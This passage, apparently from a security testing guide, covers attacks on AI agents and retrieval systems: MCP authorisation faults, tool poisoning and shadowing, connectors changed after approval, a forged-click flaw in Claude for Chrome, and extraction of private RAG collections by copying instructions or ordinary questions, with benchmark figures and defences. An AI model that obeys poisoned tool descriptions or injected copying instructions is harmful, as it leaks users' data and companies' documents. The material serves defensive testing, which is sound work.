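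Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading source code. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 222 Python projects that each had more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). Missing authorisation appeared in 154 projects and missing authentication in 129.

| Study | What it sampled | Main result | Main reason for caution |
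|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, scan | 7,973 public servers | 40.55% had no authentication | Many open servers seem to be tests |
| Zhou and colleagues, login tests | 119 OAuth servers with open registration | All had at least one flaw | Open registration was a condition of selection and the main source of flaws |
| Padilla | 414 public servers | 68 confirmed vulnerabilities | Servers that demanded a login were left out |
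| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python projects | 86% had at least one weakness | A pattern in code may not be exploitable |

Code analysis can cover software that runs on private networks, but it can't show how a company has configured that software. A program without a login may be safe on one person's laptop and dangerous on the internet. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to draft some of their search rules and refined them until they ran reliably, but that doesn't show how many matches were real faults. Their risk score gives the weakness behind confused deputies only 5 points out of 100, though they acknowledge that the true risk depends on what the server can reach.

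Missing access checks were common in all these samples, and that agreement is more useful than any of the percentages. Repeating either scan would require a new method because, according to WorkOS, which sells login software, the July 2026 revision drops the opening exchange that both studies used to recognise servers.

### Tokens for the wrong service or user

Suppose the courier's server and the company's mail server both rely on the same authorisation server. Dana's assistant sends the courier a token, as it should. If the mail server checks only that a token is genuine, a dishonest employee at the courier could use the courier's token to read Dana's email.

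The specification prevents this by tying each token to one service, called its audience. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token. The server must reject any token meant for another service and must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. If the courier's server needs data from a mapping company, it must obtain a separate token.

This second login creates more opportunities for mistakes. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to a further service on the user's behalf. Twelve required PKCE for the first login but omitted it for the second. Seven put the return address for the code into data that an attacker could alter, and didn't check the address afterwards. An attacker could therefore get Dana to log in at the correct company and have the code sent to an address the attacker controls.

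A server can also give one user another user's access. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly save the result of one login and reuse it for later calls, regardless of who makes them. If Dana logs in first, a trainee who calls the server next may get Dana's access.

Testers need two services and two user accounts to find these faults, with a different canary in each account. They present the courier's token to the mail server, which should refuse it. Then they log in with Dana's test account and make the next call from the trainee's account. If the reply contains Dana's canary, the server has used Dana's rights for the trainee's call. Repeating the test with simultaneous calls can expose mix-ups that occur only when a server is busy. To fix the fault, developers should store each user's credentials separately and select them by the identity in the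 token, never by an identifier that the model supplies.

A token can be issued for the right service and user but still allow too much, for example by letting an assistant cancel deliveries when it only needs to look up a parcel. The specification advises clients to request only the scopes they need, and servers to state which scopes a request requires. If a server doesn't state them, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum, but a careless developer might put every scope on it. When a later task needs another scope, the client requests it along with the earlier ones, so its access tends to grow. Testers should therefore examine the token after a simple task and again after a day of varied tasks.

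### Tool descriptions that steer the model

A tool server writes the descriptions of its own tools, and the client puts them into the model's context. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) uses the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions placed in a description. The user often sees only the tool's name or a short summary.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it, because its description is in the context when the model decides how to use other tools. Acharya and Gupta cite a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a tool that supplied a "fact of the day" could make an agent send out a user's entire WhatsApp history. In a related attack, shadowing, a server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted tool, or a similar description, and receives calls meant for the trusted one.

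The MCPTox benchmark tested tool poisoning with 1,312 malicious cases based on 353 tools from 45 real servers. OpenAI's o1-mini followed the malicious instructions in 72.8% of cases. That model dates from 2024, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. Acharya and Gupta attribute the result to the model's skill at following instructions, which is plausible because a tool's description is meant to tell the model how to use it.

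Honest companies can cause similar problems. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* describes a connector, Aleph, that instructed the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete. The developer presumably wanted to improve the product, but the feedback could include confidential data from the user's work. A scanner that looks for malicious phrases would probably not flag this instruction.

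Testers should read the full tool descriptions that the model receives, including the description of each input field. They can then connect their own server, put a harmless instruction to call an unrelated tool in one of its descriptions, and check the application's log for that call. Connecting a second server with a look-alike tool shows whether the application can send a call to the wrong server.

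Several fixes help with part of the problem. The application can label each tool with its server, so that two tools with the same name stay distinct. Staff can approve the exact text of a description, and a digital signature can then show that nobody has altered it, but not that the publisher is honest. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 published defences with a list of 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. They say their own combined design covers 91%, but this is a theoretical figure for the kinds of attack it addresses, not the share of attacks it would stop.

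The most dependable defense is to load fewer tools. If the assistant connects to the courier only when someone asks about a parcel, and can't open other customers' records during that task, a poisoned tool description can do much less harm.

### Changes after approval

The company might carefully review the courier's connector and approve its only tool, which tracks parcels. A month later, the courier could add a tool that redirects them. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article from July, reported that permissions had changed in about a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors within six weeks.

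The original study, by PromptArmor, supports a weaker claim. It followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) had changed in some way. Most of the changes didn't involve permissions:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accepted different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding general instructions to the model's context | 283 |
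| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content | 21 |

One connector, Brex, accounted for 16 of the 86 new scopes, so at most 71 connectors, less than 3% of the total, requested wider permissions. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes and has an interest in making them look alarming. A rewritten description may just correct a spelling mistake.

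Counting scopes alone understates the risk, because a connector whose token already allows it to edit files can add a tool for deleting them without requesting a new scope. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools to 24 during the study, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10. PromptArmor reports that changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. The user's original approval may therefore cover tools that didn't exist when they gave it.

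A dishonest publisher could offer a harmless tool and change it after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. Padilla tested for this by comparing a server's list of tools at the start with the list 30 seconds later, or after calling a tool. The comparison misses any change made after the second list is taken. A penetration tester who controls a test server can get the connector approved, then rewrite a description, add an input field and introduce a tool that deletes data. The tester records which changes the application blocks, which it announces and which the model can use immediately.

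The simplest fix is to save a copy of everything the company approved and block anything that differs from it until someone has reviewed the change. According to PromptArmor, Claude's settings let administrators allow a tool, block it or require approval for each use. But with 1,127 descriptions rewritten in six weeks, staff could easily start approving changes without reading them. Companies could reasonably accept small changes to read-only tools automatically and have staff review new inputs, new scopes and changes to tools that can write or send data.

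Even a perfect comparison can't detect a change in the code behind a tool whose description stays the same. The courier could start keeping a copy of every address it receives without changing anything in the list of tools. The only protection is to limit what the assistant sends and what the courier's token allows.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Attackers can sometimes cross a trust boundary without misleading the model. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, lets Claude read and use websites where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security, the company behind the Azure DevOps demonstration, published research showing that another extension could start some of Claude's tasks by faking a click.

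The problem grew out of an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX explained that Claude's extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking where the script came from. Other browser extensions can add scripts to a page, so they could give Claude any instruction. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

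Claude's extension started one of these tasks when it detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore add the button to the page, choose a task and simulate the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that the earlier repair had changed what outsiders could request without changing who could make requests.

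In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. Manifold demonstrated the trigger, so a full penetration test would also need to check whether the other extension could obtain the contents of the emails Claude read.

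Manifold found a second weakness in how the extension chose its mode. A setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off all requests for approval. Only the extension could create that address, so an outsider could not use the setting directly. Anthropic closed the report as informative, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. That supports a low severity rating, but the setting is still worth removing because, if a later bug let an outsider set the address, the forged click would work without approval even for cautious users.

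Anthropic received both reports on 21 May and acknowledged them the next day. It closed the report about the click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it described as open "pending a complete fix". Its internal ClaudeBleed report was marked as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found that both weaknesses remained. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a fix or responded publicly to Manifold's findings.

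Manifold classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection, which seems wrong. Anthropic wrote the text of all nine tasks, so the attacker wrote no instructions for the model. Claude followed instructions from its own software, and the attack worked the same way with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. Claude for Chrome left beta in August with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). A defence that scans for malicious text would not flag a task that Anthropic wrote.

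Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects simulated clicks. This would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but a script that controls the page might still disguise the button so that a real person clicks it. It would be safer to ask for confirmation in the extension's own window, which scripts on the page can't alter, and to name the account Claude is about to read.

The same mistaken trust turned up again in November. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman described how an extension with control of claude.ai could use a feature called Dispatch to make Claude's desktop application run code, even on a different computer with the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine. A test that only feeds the model malicious text would miss this kind of fault, so testers should also list every program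 and web page that can start a task and try to start one from each without the user's involvement.

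## Extracting a private document collection by asking questions

Paying users are among those who could copy a company's documents out of its retrieval system. Suppose the appliance company also sells independent workshops a subscription to a repair assistant, a RAG system with 4,000 chunks of notes by the company's engineers. A mechanic may ask why a kettle keeps tripping the fuse, and the assistant answers from the notes. The contract forbids copying the notes as a whole, because a rival could connect a copy to any language model and sell the same service.

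The mechanic has a right to each answer but not to the whole collection. This differs from a user reaching documents never meant for them, or a third party stealing data through someone else's session.

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, a paid troubleshooting assistant that draws on a vendor's support tickets and internal notes. The paper distinguishes explicit extraction, in which the attacker tells the model to repeat the retrieved text, from implicit extraction, in which the attacker asks ordinary questions and pieces the collection together from the answers.

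### Reaching new chunks and getting them copied

In an explicit attack, the topic of each question has to make the retriever fetch chunks that the attacker hasn't seen, and an added instruction has to make the model reproduce them.

The first part is difficult because the attacker doesn't know what the collection contains. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares six published attacks that handle this differently. TGTB and PIDE ask questions prepared in advance, while the other four use the answers they get to choose what to ask next. For example, RAG-Thief writes a continuation of a passage it has already obtained, in an attempt to match the next chunk of the same document, and PoR ("Pirates of the RAG") explores keywords.

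In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack that doesn't need a language model to write its questions. It alters the words of a recovered chunk until the new text's embedding is far from those of the chunk and earlier variations. They tested it on five small RAG systems with 1,000 documents each. With 2,000 questions, it recovered between 68.5% and 79.3% of the documents from three systems. With 1,000 questions, it recovered 92.1% and 96.9% from the other two. Recovering half of a collection took between 208 and 997 questions.

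New chunks become harder to find as an attack goes on. If each question fetched k random chunks from a collection of M, the expected share fetched at least once after n questions would be 1 − (1 − k/M)^n. At five chunks per question, an attacker would need about 550 questions to reach half of the repair notes and 2,400 to reach 95%. Real retrieval is less even, because some chunks are close to many questions and others to almost none. In a longer run by Zhang and colleagues, PoR covered 30.4% of a collection after 500 questions, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last 1,000 questions added only 1.5 percentage points.

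An ideal attacker would always ask the question expected to fetch the most new chunks. Yao and colleagues prove that this strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a question's expected gain never increases as the attacker learns more.

The guarantee doesn't extend to real attacks, because an attacker can't see which chunks the retriever fetched and so can't calculate the gain. Yao and colleagues' program, RAGCrawler, estimates the gain by mapping the things and relationships mentioned in the answers and looking for gaps, such as a fault with no known repair. With 1,000 ordinary-looking questions, it made the retriever fetch 66.8% of the documents on average. The answers may have revealed much less, since a model can use just one sentence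 from a chunk.

### How to measure a leak

Zhang and colleagues measure the two parts of an attack separately. Let the attacker ask N questions. For question i, the retriever fetches a set C_i of k chunks and the model returns an answer R_i. Sim(R_i, c) is the share of chunk c's words that appear in the answer in the same order, with gaps allowed (a measure called ROUGE-L recall). A chunk counts as leaked if this share exceeds 0.5, so L_i = {c ∈ C_i : Sim(R_i, c) > 0.5} is the set of chunks leaked by answer i. The three measures are:

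- **Retrieval coverage:** |C_1 ∪ … ∪ C_N| / (kN), the number of different chunks fetched, divided by the most that N questions could fetch.
- **Leak-trigger rate:** the number of questions for which L_i is not empty, divided by N.
- **Cumulative leakage:** |L_1 ∪ … ∪ L_N| / (kN), the number of different chunks leaked, divided by the same maximum.

Zhang and colleagues found that cumulative leakage is close to coverage multiplied by the trigger rate. For example, when TGTB attacked a system that used Gemini-3-flash to answer questions about emails from the energy company Enron, coverage was 87.4% and the trigger rate was 88.5%. Multiplying them gives 77%, and the measured leakage was 72.3%.

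One reason for the gap is that a question counts as a trigger even if the answer reproduces only one of the chunks retrieved for it. The approximation can be far off when partial copying is common. For IKEA, an attack designed to use ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 had a coverage of 61.1% and a trigger rate of 71.8% on a financial collection. The product is 44%, but the measured leakage was 22.9%.

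These percentages are shares of the most the attack could extract, not of the whole collection. The retriever returned five chunks per question, so 200 questions could leak at most 1,000. The Enron collection contains 577,401 emails, so even a perfect score would be less than 0.2% of it. Coşğun and colleagues instead divide by the size of the whole collection. A score of about 70% therefore represents some 700 documents in both studies, but only in theirs is that most of the collection.

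Testers should report both the number of chunks extracted and their share of the collection, because which figure matters depends on the documents. A leak of seven hundred confidential emails would be serious no matter how many others stayed private, but a rival who wants to replace the repair assistant needs a large share of the notes.

### Why one attack leaks 88% or 7%

Zhang and colleagues ran their six attacks against fourteen models, with 200 questions per attack. They tested six of the models on all four collections, which contained scientific, medical and financial texts as well as the Enron emails. The table shows the average results of two of the attacks on the emails across three versions of the retrieval system.

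| Attack | Model | Retrieval coverage | Leak-trigger rate | Cumulative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | Gemini-3-flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.3% |
| PoR | GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| PoR | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief | Gemini-3-flash | 69.4% | 61.0% | 44.4% |
| RAG-Thief | GPT-5.1 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| RAG-Thief | DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8% | 97.3% | 64.4% |

PoR reached most of the available chunks in all three systems, but DeepSeek-V3 rarely followed PoR's instruction to copy them. It followed RAG-Thief's instruction almost every time, while GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. A tester who tried only one of these attacks could pass a system that would leak most of its documents to the other.

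An attacker can also easily combine the questions from one attack with the instruction from another. On the scientific collection with Qwen-3-8B, TGTB's questions produced 18.8% leakage with TGTB's instruction and 37.9% with RAG-Thief's. Testers should therefore vary the questions and the instruction separately. If coverage is high but leakage is low, the model's reaction to one wording of the instruction may be the only thing protecting the documents.

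Many retrieval systems include a rewriter, which turns a user's question into several better search queries. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the rewriter also improved badly designed attack questions, so they reached more chunks. A reranker, which reorders the search results, made little difference.

Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's trigger rate with its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. The correlation was 0.578 (p = 0.039), but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.85. About half of the models the paper lists are also from one family, Qwen, so they aren't really independent examples.

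Following instructions well may make a model easier to extract from, since a request to copy the retrieved text is itself an instruction. But models also differ in size, developer and safety training, any of which could affect both scores. The pattern also has clear exceptions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on IFEval than GPT-5.1 (91.5% against 86.3%), yet on the Enron emails TGTB extracted 20.7% from o4-mini and 69.5% from GPT-5.1.

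A better experiment would be to train two versions of one model that differ only in how well they follow instructions, then attack both. It should also include an operator's rule against copying, because a model that follows instructions well might obey that rule more reliably, and the correlation could then disappear or reverse. Until someone runs this experiment, a company has little reason to pick a less capable model for security, and can instead test the model it wants to use.

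### What four common defences stop, and what they cost

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences against six attacks in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, presented at the KDD conference in August. The test collections were medical conversations, the Enron emails, Harry Potter texts and descriptions of Pokémon. One of the attacks, CopyBreak, is a later version of RAG-Thief.

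| Defence | How it works | What it stopped | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query block | A second model rejects questions that seem intended to extract documents | Most attacks with an open copying instruction, but not IKEA | May reject a fair request for an exact quotation |
| Similarity threshold | The retriever drops chunks that are not similar enough to the question | Mainly attacks with unnatural questions; much less effective against CopyBreak and IKEA | Relevant chunks go missing as the threshold rises |
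| System block | The operator's instructions forbid the model to reveal raw or private text | Much of the copying, but IKEA lost little | May refuse useful answers about sensitive documents |
| Summary | The model must summarise only what the question needs | Word-for-word copying in all the attacks | May lose exact wording and detail |

The benchmark measured the loss of relevant chunks under a threshold; the other drawbacks in the table follow from how the defences work. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from 2024, so the results for query blocks, system blocks and summaries may be quite different today. The threshold results are likely to stay valid longer, because the retriever applies the threshold before the answering model sees anything.

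The threshold reduced the retrieval score of DGEA, an attack that builds unnatural strings of text, from 60.9 to 24.0, but raised IKEA's from 24.5 to 31.3. The IKEA result looks like a mistake, because a filter that only removes chunks can hardly help an attacker find more of them.

The score can rise after filtering because it divides the number of distinct chunks by all the chunks retrieved, including repeats. In an invented example, 200 questions retrieve 1,000 chunks, of which 245 are distinct, for a score of 24.5%. If a threshold then removes 400 results and leaves 188 distinct chunks among the remaining 600, the score rises to 31.3%, even though the attacker has reached 57 fewer chunks. A defender should therefore check the number of distinct chunks before deciding that a filter has backfired.

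A similarity threshold that works in one system may also be useless in another. In the benchmark, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 stopped almost all retrieval by the attacks but also removed much of what honest users needed. Zhang and colleagues list a threshold of 0.75 among their settings and still measured leakage of up to 88.3%. The spread of similarity scores differs between embedding models, so a company has to choose its threshold by testing on its own users' questions.

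#### Filters on questions and answers

Zhang and colleagues also combined a detector for suspicious questions with a filter on the answers. In one test with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial collection, an attack based on PIDE leaked 57.5% without protection and 0.2% with the detector. When they disguised the copying instruction as a routine task, leakage rose to 59.6% despite the detector, and adding the answer filter reduced it only to 26.5%.

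The answer filter blocked a response if its ROUGE-L F1 score against the retrieved text exceeded 0.5. F1 combines recall, the share of the source that appears in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer that comes from the source. Suppose the retriever supplies five chunks of equal length and the model copies one of them exactly. Measured against all five together, the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33, and it passes. If the filter instead compares the answer with each chunk separately, an answer that copies all five also passes, because its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1 against each chunk, which again gives 0.33. Developers can catch both cases by calculating recall for each chunk, as the leakage measure does.

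General safety filters are a poor substitute because they look for harmful content, and a private document, such as a note on kettle thermostats, may contain none. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, left the same PIDE-based attack almost unchanged at 56.8%. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard to check both the questions and the answers in their five systems. It rejected 1.2 to 40.8% of their questions, and their attack still recovered 50.7 to 96.3% of the documents on the four systems where it remained the strongest.

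#### Summaries and rewritten collections

Some systems run a separate summariser over the retrieved text before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this usually reduces leakage a great deal, but often also greatly reduces faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. With Gemma-3-27B on the scientific collection, leakage fell from 20.2% to 0.9% and faithfulness from 86.4% to 41.4%. The trade-off was better on the financial collection, where leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5% and faithfulness from 89.6% to 78.5%. On the medical collection, the summariser slightly increased leakage for two of the six models.

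A company could instead rewrite the whole collection before indexing it, so that the original wording can't be copied. In tests on the two fictional collections, Qi and colleagues found that one such method, SAGE, worked better than the summary and system blocks. They estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, and they call this impractical for large collections. Rewriting 4,000 repair notes at similar rates would cost a few dollars. Accuracy is the bigger worry for those notes, because a wrong voltage in a rewritten note could lead to an injury.

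### Extraction with ordinary questions

IKEA, the attack described in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), got past several of these defences because the attacker doesn't ask the model to copy anything. The attacker starts with the collection's general topic, which is usually public, and generates a list of related concepts. They ask a natural question about one concept, then move to neighbouring ones while the answers remain useful. They avoid concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers.

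Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracts more than 91% of text chunks. In LeakDojo, IKEA's leakage ranged from 1.0% to 30.6% across the six main models. The two studies measured different things and used slightly different versions of the attack.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 256 ordinary questions | 200 questions with an explicit copying instruction added |
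| What counts as extracted | Every chunk retrieved for an answer that isn't a refusal | A chunk with more than half of its words in the answer, in order |
| Result without extra defences | 38 to 91% on the three main collections | 1.0 to 30.6% |
| Effect of input defences | From 87 to 88% on medical conversations with Llama 3.1 8B | From 13.6 to 0.3% on financial texts with DeepSeek-V3 |

Zhang and colleagues added the copying instruction because they measure copied text, which IKEA doesn't normally request. The instruction removed IKEA's main advantage, so their detector's success against the altered version gives no reason to think it would stop the original. Qi and colleagues kept IKEA's questions ordinary in their benchmark, and the query block was ineffective against it.

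Neither measure suits an attack like this. Wang and colleagues' measure overstates what the attacker gets, because it counts every retrieved chunk even if the answer uses only one sentence from one of them. In their results, the average word overlap between an answer and its closest chunk was only 0.18 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. LeakDojo's measure is too strict. If the assistant explained every step of a repair in its own words, the rival would have what it wanted, but the measured leakage would be zero.

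The attack behind the 91% figure reached less than 1% of the collection, which holds about 112,000 medical conversations. At four chunks per question, its 256 questions could retrieve at most 1,024 of them.

Some of the disagreement remains even when the measures are similar. Qi and colleagues' score of 24.5 for IKEA is also a share of retrieved chunks, and their collections mostly overlap with Wang and colleagues', but the score is far lower than 38 to 91%. The studies used different retrievers and settings, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

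A more useful test is whether the stolen answers can replace the original service. Wang and colleagues asked 512 innocuous-looking questions about a Pokémon collection protected by input defences and built a substitute RAG system from the answers. The substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right. Systems built with RAG-Thief and DGEA got none right because the defences had blocked those attacks completely. Wang and colleagues describe the substitute's performance as close to the original's, but the original scored 94% in another of their tests, so a rival using the substitute would have a much worse product.

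Monitoring the pattern of questions helped only a little against IKEA. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of questions from attackers and ordinary users. It recognised RAG-Thief and DGEA perfectly, but it caught only 24% of IKEA's activity at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of honest use. At that setting, a company with 300 honest subscribers might have to investigate about 30 of them each time it checked, and would still miss most attackers of this kind.

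They also tried replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. This reduced IKEA's score from 61% to 13%, but the system's own accuracy fell from 94% to zero. That loss is surprisingly large for such a small change, and whatever the cause, it makes the system unusable.

### Collections stored as graphs

Some retrieval systems store facts as well as passages. In Graph RAG, software processes the documents in advance and builds a graph of entities, such as people or products, and the relationships between them. It might use the repair notes to link a kettle model to a faulty thermostat, and the thermostat to its replacement part. The graph helps with questions whose answers are spread over many documents.

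Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical conversations, then asked 250 questions in each attack. The graph systems leaked less of the original text than ordinary RAG but were significantly more vulnerable to extraction of entities and relationships. The leakage figures average the share of retrieved items that each answer revealed, so they don't measure how much of the graph an attacker could collect.

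Qi and colleagues also found that attackers obtained more private information per retrieved word when the collection consisted of short statements of fact. Attackers obtained the least from fixed-length chunks, because these split passages and repeat some text where they overlap.

A graph could reduce the risk if the company mainly wants to protect its wording, as the publisher of a licensed manual might. It is a worse choice if the facts are the valuable part. A rival doesn't need the engineers' sentences if it can obtain a list of which part fixes which fault, and a filter that looks for copied sentences may not detect that list.

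Liu and colleagues found that summaries reduced leakage when the attacker was collecting anything available, but could increase it when the attacker wanted a specific fact. A good summary leaves out irrelevant text and keeps the sensitive detail the attacker asked for.

### When copying is a breach and when it is the service

The repair assistant is meant to pass on what is in the notes. If a mechanic asks for a safety warning, an exact quotation is better than a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues found that systems whose answers were more faithful to the retrieved text also tended to leak more, as one would expect if quoting the source makes answers more faithful. A system can therefore have a high leakage score while working as intended.

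Whether a reproduced chunk is a breach depends on what the user is allowed to obtain. A full copy of the public returns policy is not a breach. The terms of a licensed manual may allow an answer to include a paragraph but not a chapter. A subscriber can see any single repair note, but not half the collection. If an engineer's note contains a customer's name and address, however, revealing them in even one answer is a breach. A limit on the number of questions can't prevent that, so the company should remove such details before indexing the notes or make those notes inaccessible to the workshops.

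A tester also needs to know which sentences in an answer came from the private collection, because the assistant mixes them with what the model learned in training. A general explanation of how thermostats work, for example, reveals nothing about the company. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same question to a RAG system and to a model without the collection, then trained a classifier on the differences to find the sentences that came from private documents. The classifier was more than 90% accurate when the collection covered one subject and about 80% accurate when it covered several.

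Chen and colleagues treat any information that both systems can provide as public and therefore harmless. That is reasonable for the text itself, but a document's presence in a collection can be sensitive even if its contents are public. For example, a law firm's clients would not want a rival to learn that the firm keeps newspaper articles about them. Testers can still use the comparison as a control, especially for famous texts such as Harry Potter, which a model might reproduce without retrieving anything.

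Implicit extraction is harder to classify because each question could come from an honest subscriber. A large workshop with thirty mechanics could ask 1,000 questions in a month. Yao and colleagues call collecting such answers stealing, which it would be under a contract that forbids copying. But the software cannot detect a subscriber's intentions, so the company needs a limit based on something the software can measure.

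### Limits on what one account can collect

The simplest limit is a quota. At 50 questions a day and five chunks per question, a subscriber would need at least 16 days to retrieve all 4,000 repair notes. Reaching half of them would take about 11 days by the random-draw formula. A quota gives the company time to notice the extraction, but an attacker can open more accounts. With ten accounts, the minimum for the whole collection falls to less than two days.

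The company can also record the chunks retrieved for each account and count the distinct ones. This count is the numerator of the coverage formula, and the company can calculate it exactly, which an attacker can't. The count depends on what the retriever returns, so an attacker can't lower it by making the questions sound more natural. A mechanic who mostly repairs two brands of kettle will keep retrieving the same notes, while an attacker's count has to keep rising for the attack to succeed.

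Some honest users, such as a new mechanic who is curious about everything, will also have high counts, so it would be sensible to try shorter answers or a call from the sales team before blocking an account. The company should also combine the counts of accounts that share a payment card or belong to the same business. An attacker could get around this by hiding the links between accounts, but would have to pay for all of them.

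To test these limits, the owner and the testers first need to agree on how much a subscriber may take. A suitable goal might be "use one workshop account to obtain the useful content of 10% of the notes within 30 days of normal quota". The testers can plant an invented fact in each of 100 randomly chosen notes in the test copy, run both explicit and implicit attacks, then give the collected answers to a separate model and question it about the 100 facts. If it gets 23 right, the attacker has obtained roughly 23% of the useful content, whether the assistant quoted the notes or paraphrased them.

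The testers should run explicit attacks with several different copying instructions, for the reason PoR and RAG-Thief illustrate. They should also check whether the quota covers the website, mobile app and API together, since separate counters would triple the allowance. The report should state how many questions they had asked when the first alert reached staff. If the alert arrived after 900 questions, and the attacker already had a quarter of the notes by then, the company has set the alert threshold too high.

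## Access control in retrieval stores and agent memory

Unlike the mechanic in the previous section, who was allowed to see any single repair note, Dana isn't allowed to see any part of the finance department's memo about refund fraud, and she can't open it on the company's file server. The support assistant may show it to her anyway, because the assistant searches a copy of the memo, and the file server's access rules protect only the original.

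### How permissions get lost in the copy

Indexing software has to read every document it copies, so companies often give it a service account that can open them all. The file server receives requests only from that account, so it can't check the permissions of the employees who later read the text. Each chunk of a document should be stored with a list of the people and groups allowed to read it, but a simple indexing program may store only the text, its embedding and a file name.

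Even a complete list goes out of date. If the index updates its permissions every 24 hours, an employee who leaves the finance department may be able to retrieve the memo until the next update. If the assistant also reuses stored answers for up to an hour, the delay can reach 25 hours. Groups make this harder to manage, because moving one person to another group can change their rights to thousands of documents without altering any file. An indexer that checks only for edited files will miss the change.

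The risk is greater when customers share a store. If the appliance company let 300 workshops upload their own job records to the repair assistant, it could keep them all in one index and mark each chunk with a workshop number. A single query that didn't filter by that number could then return one workshop's records to a competitor.

Asana, which makes project-management software, failed to keep customers' data separate in 2025. In early May it launched an MCP server that let chat assistants work with customers' projects. On 4 June it found a bug that "could have potentially exposed certain information" to MCP users in other organisations, according to its disclosure, quoted by UpGuard (2025). Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) reports that the data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated the bug affected about 1,000 customers.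 Asana switched the server off from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, according to SANS's security newsletter, *NewsBites*.

A fault in the tool server caused the exposure, not an outside attacker, so making the model more cautious would not have fixed it. Testers can look for such faults before launch by running the two-account canary test used for connectors, with accounts at two invented companies.

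### Where to apply the filter

A company can filter chunks before the search or after it, or give each group of readers a separate index.

| Approach | How it works | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | The database searches only chunks that the employee may read | Every chunk needs current permissions, and a narrow filter can slow the search or make it miss good matches | Permissions are out of date, or a chunk has no list and the software treats it as public |
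| Filter after retrieval | The retriever searches everything, then software drops forbidden chunks | The retriever has to fetch many more chunks to leave enough | Forbidden text reaches a log, cache or reranker before the filter, or a gap in the results reveals that something matched |
| Separate indexes | Each customer or department has its own index | Storage and upkeep grow, and shared documents need several copies | The application opens the wrong index, or an index contains documents that only some of its users may read |

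Filtering chunks by permission after retrieval can leave very few. Suppose Dana is allowed to read 10% of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to similarity. Of five retrieved chunks, an average of 0.5 pass the filter, and there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none do. The retriever would need to fetch about 50 chunks to leave five on average. A question about refund fraud could leave even fewer, because most of the closest matches would be finance documents that Dana can't read.

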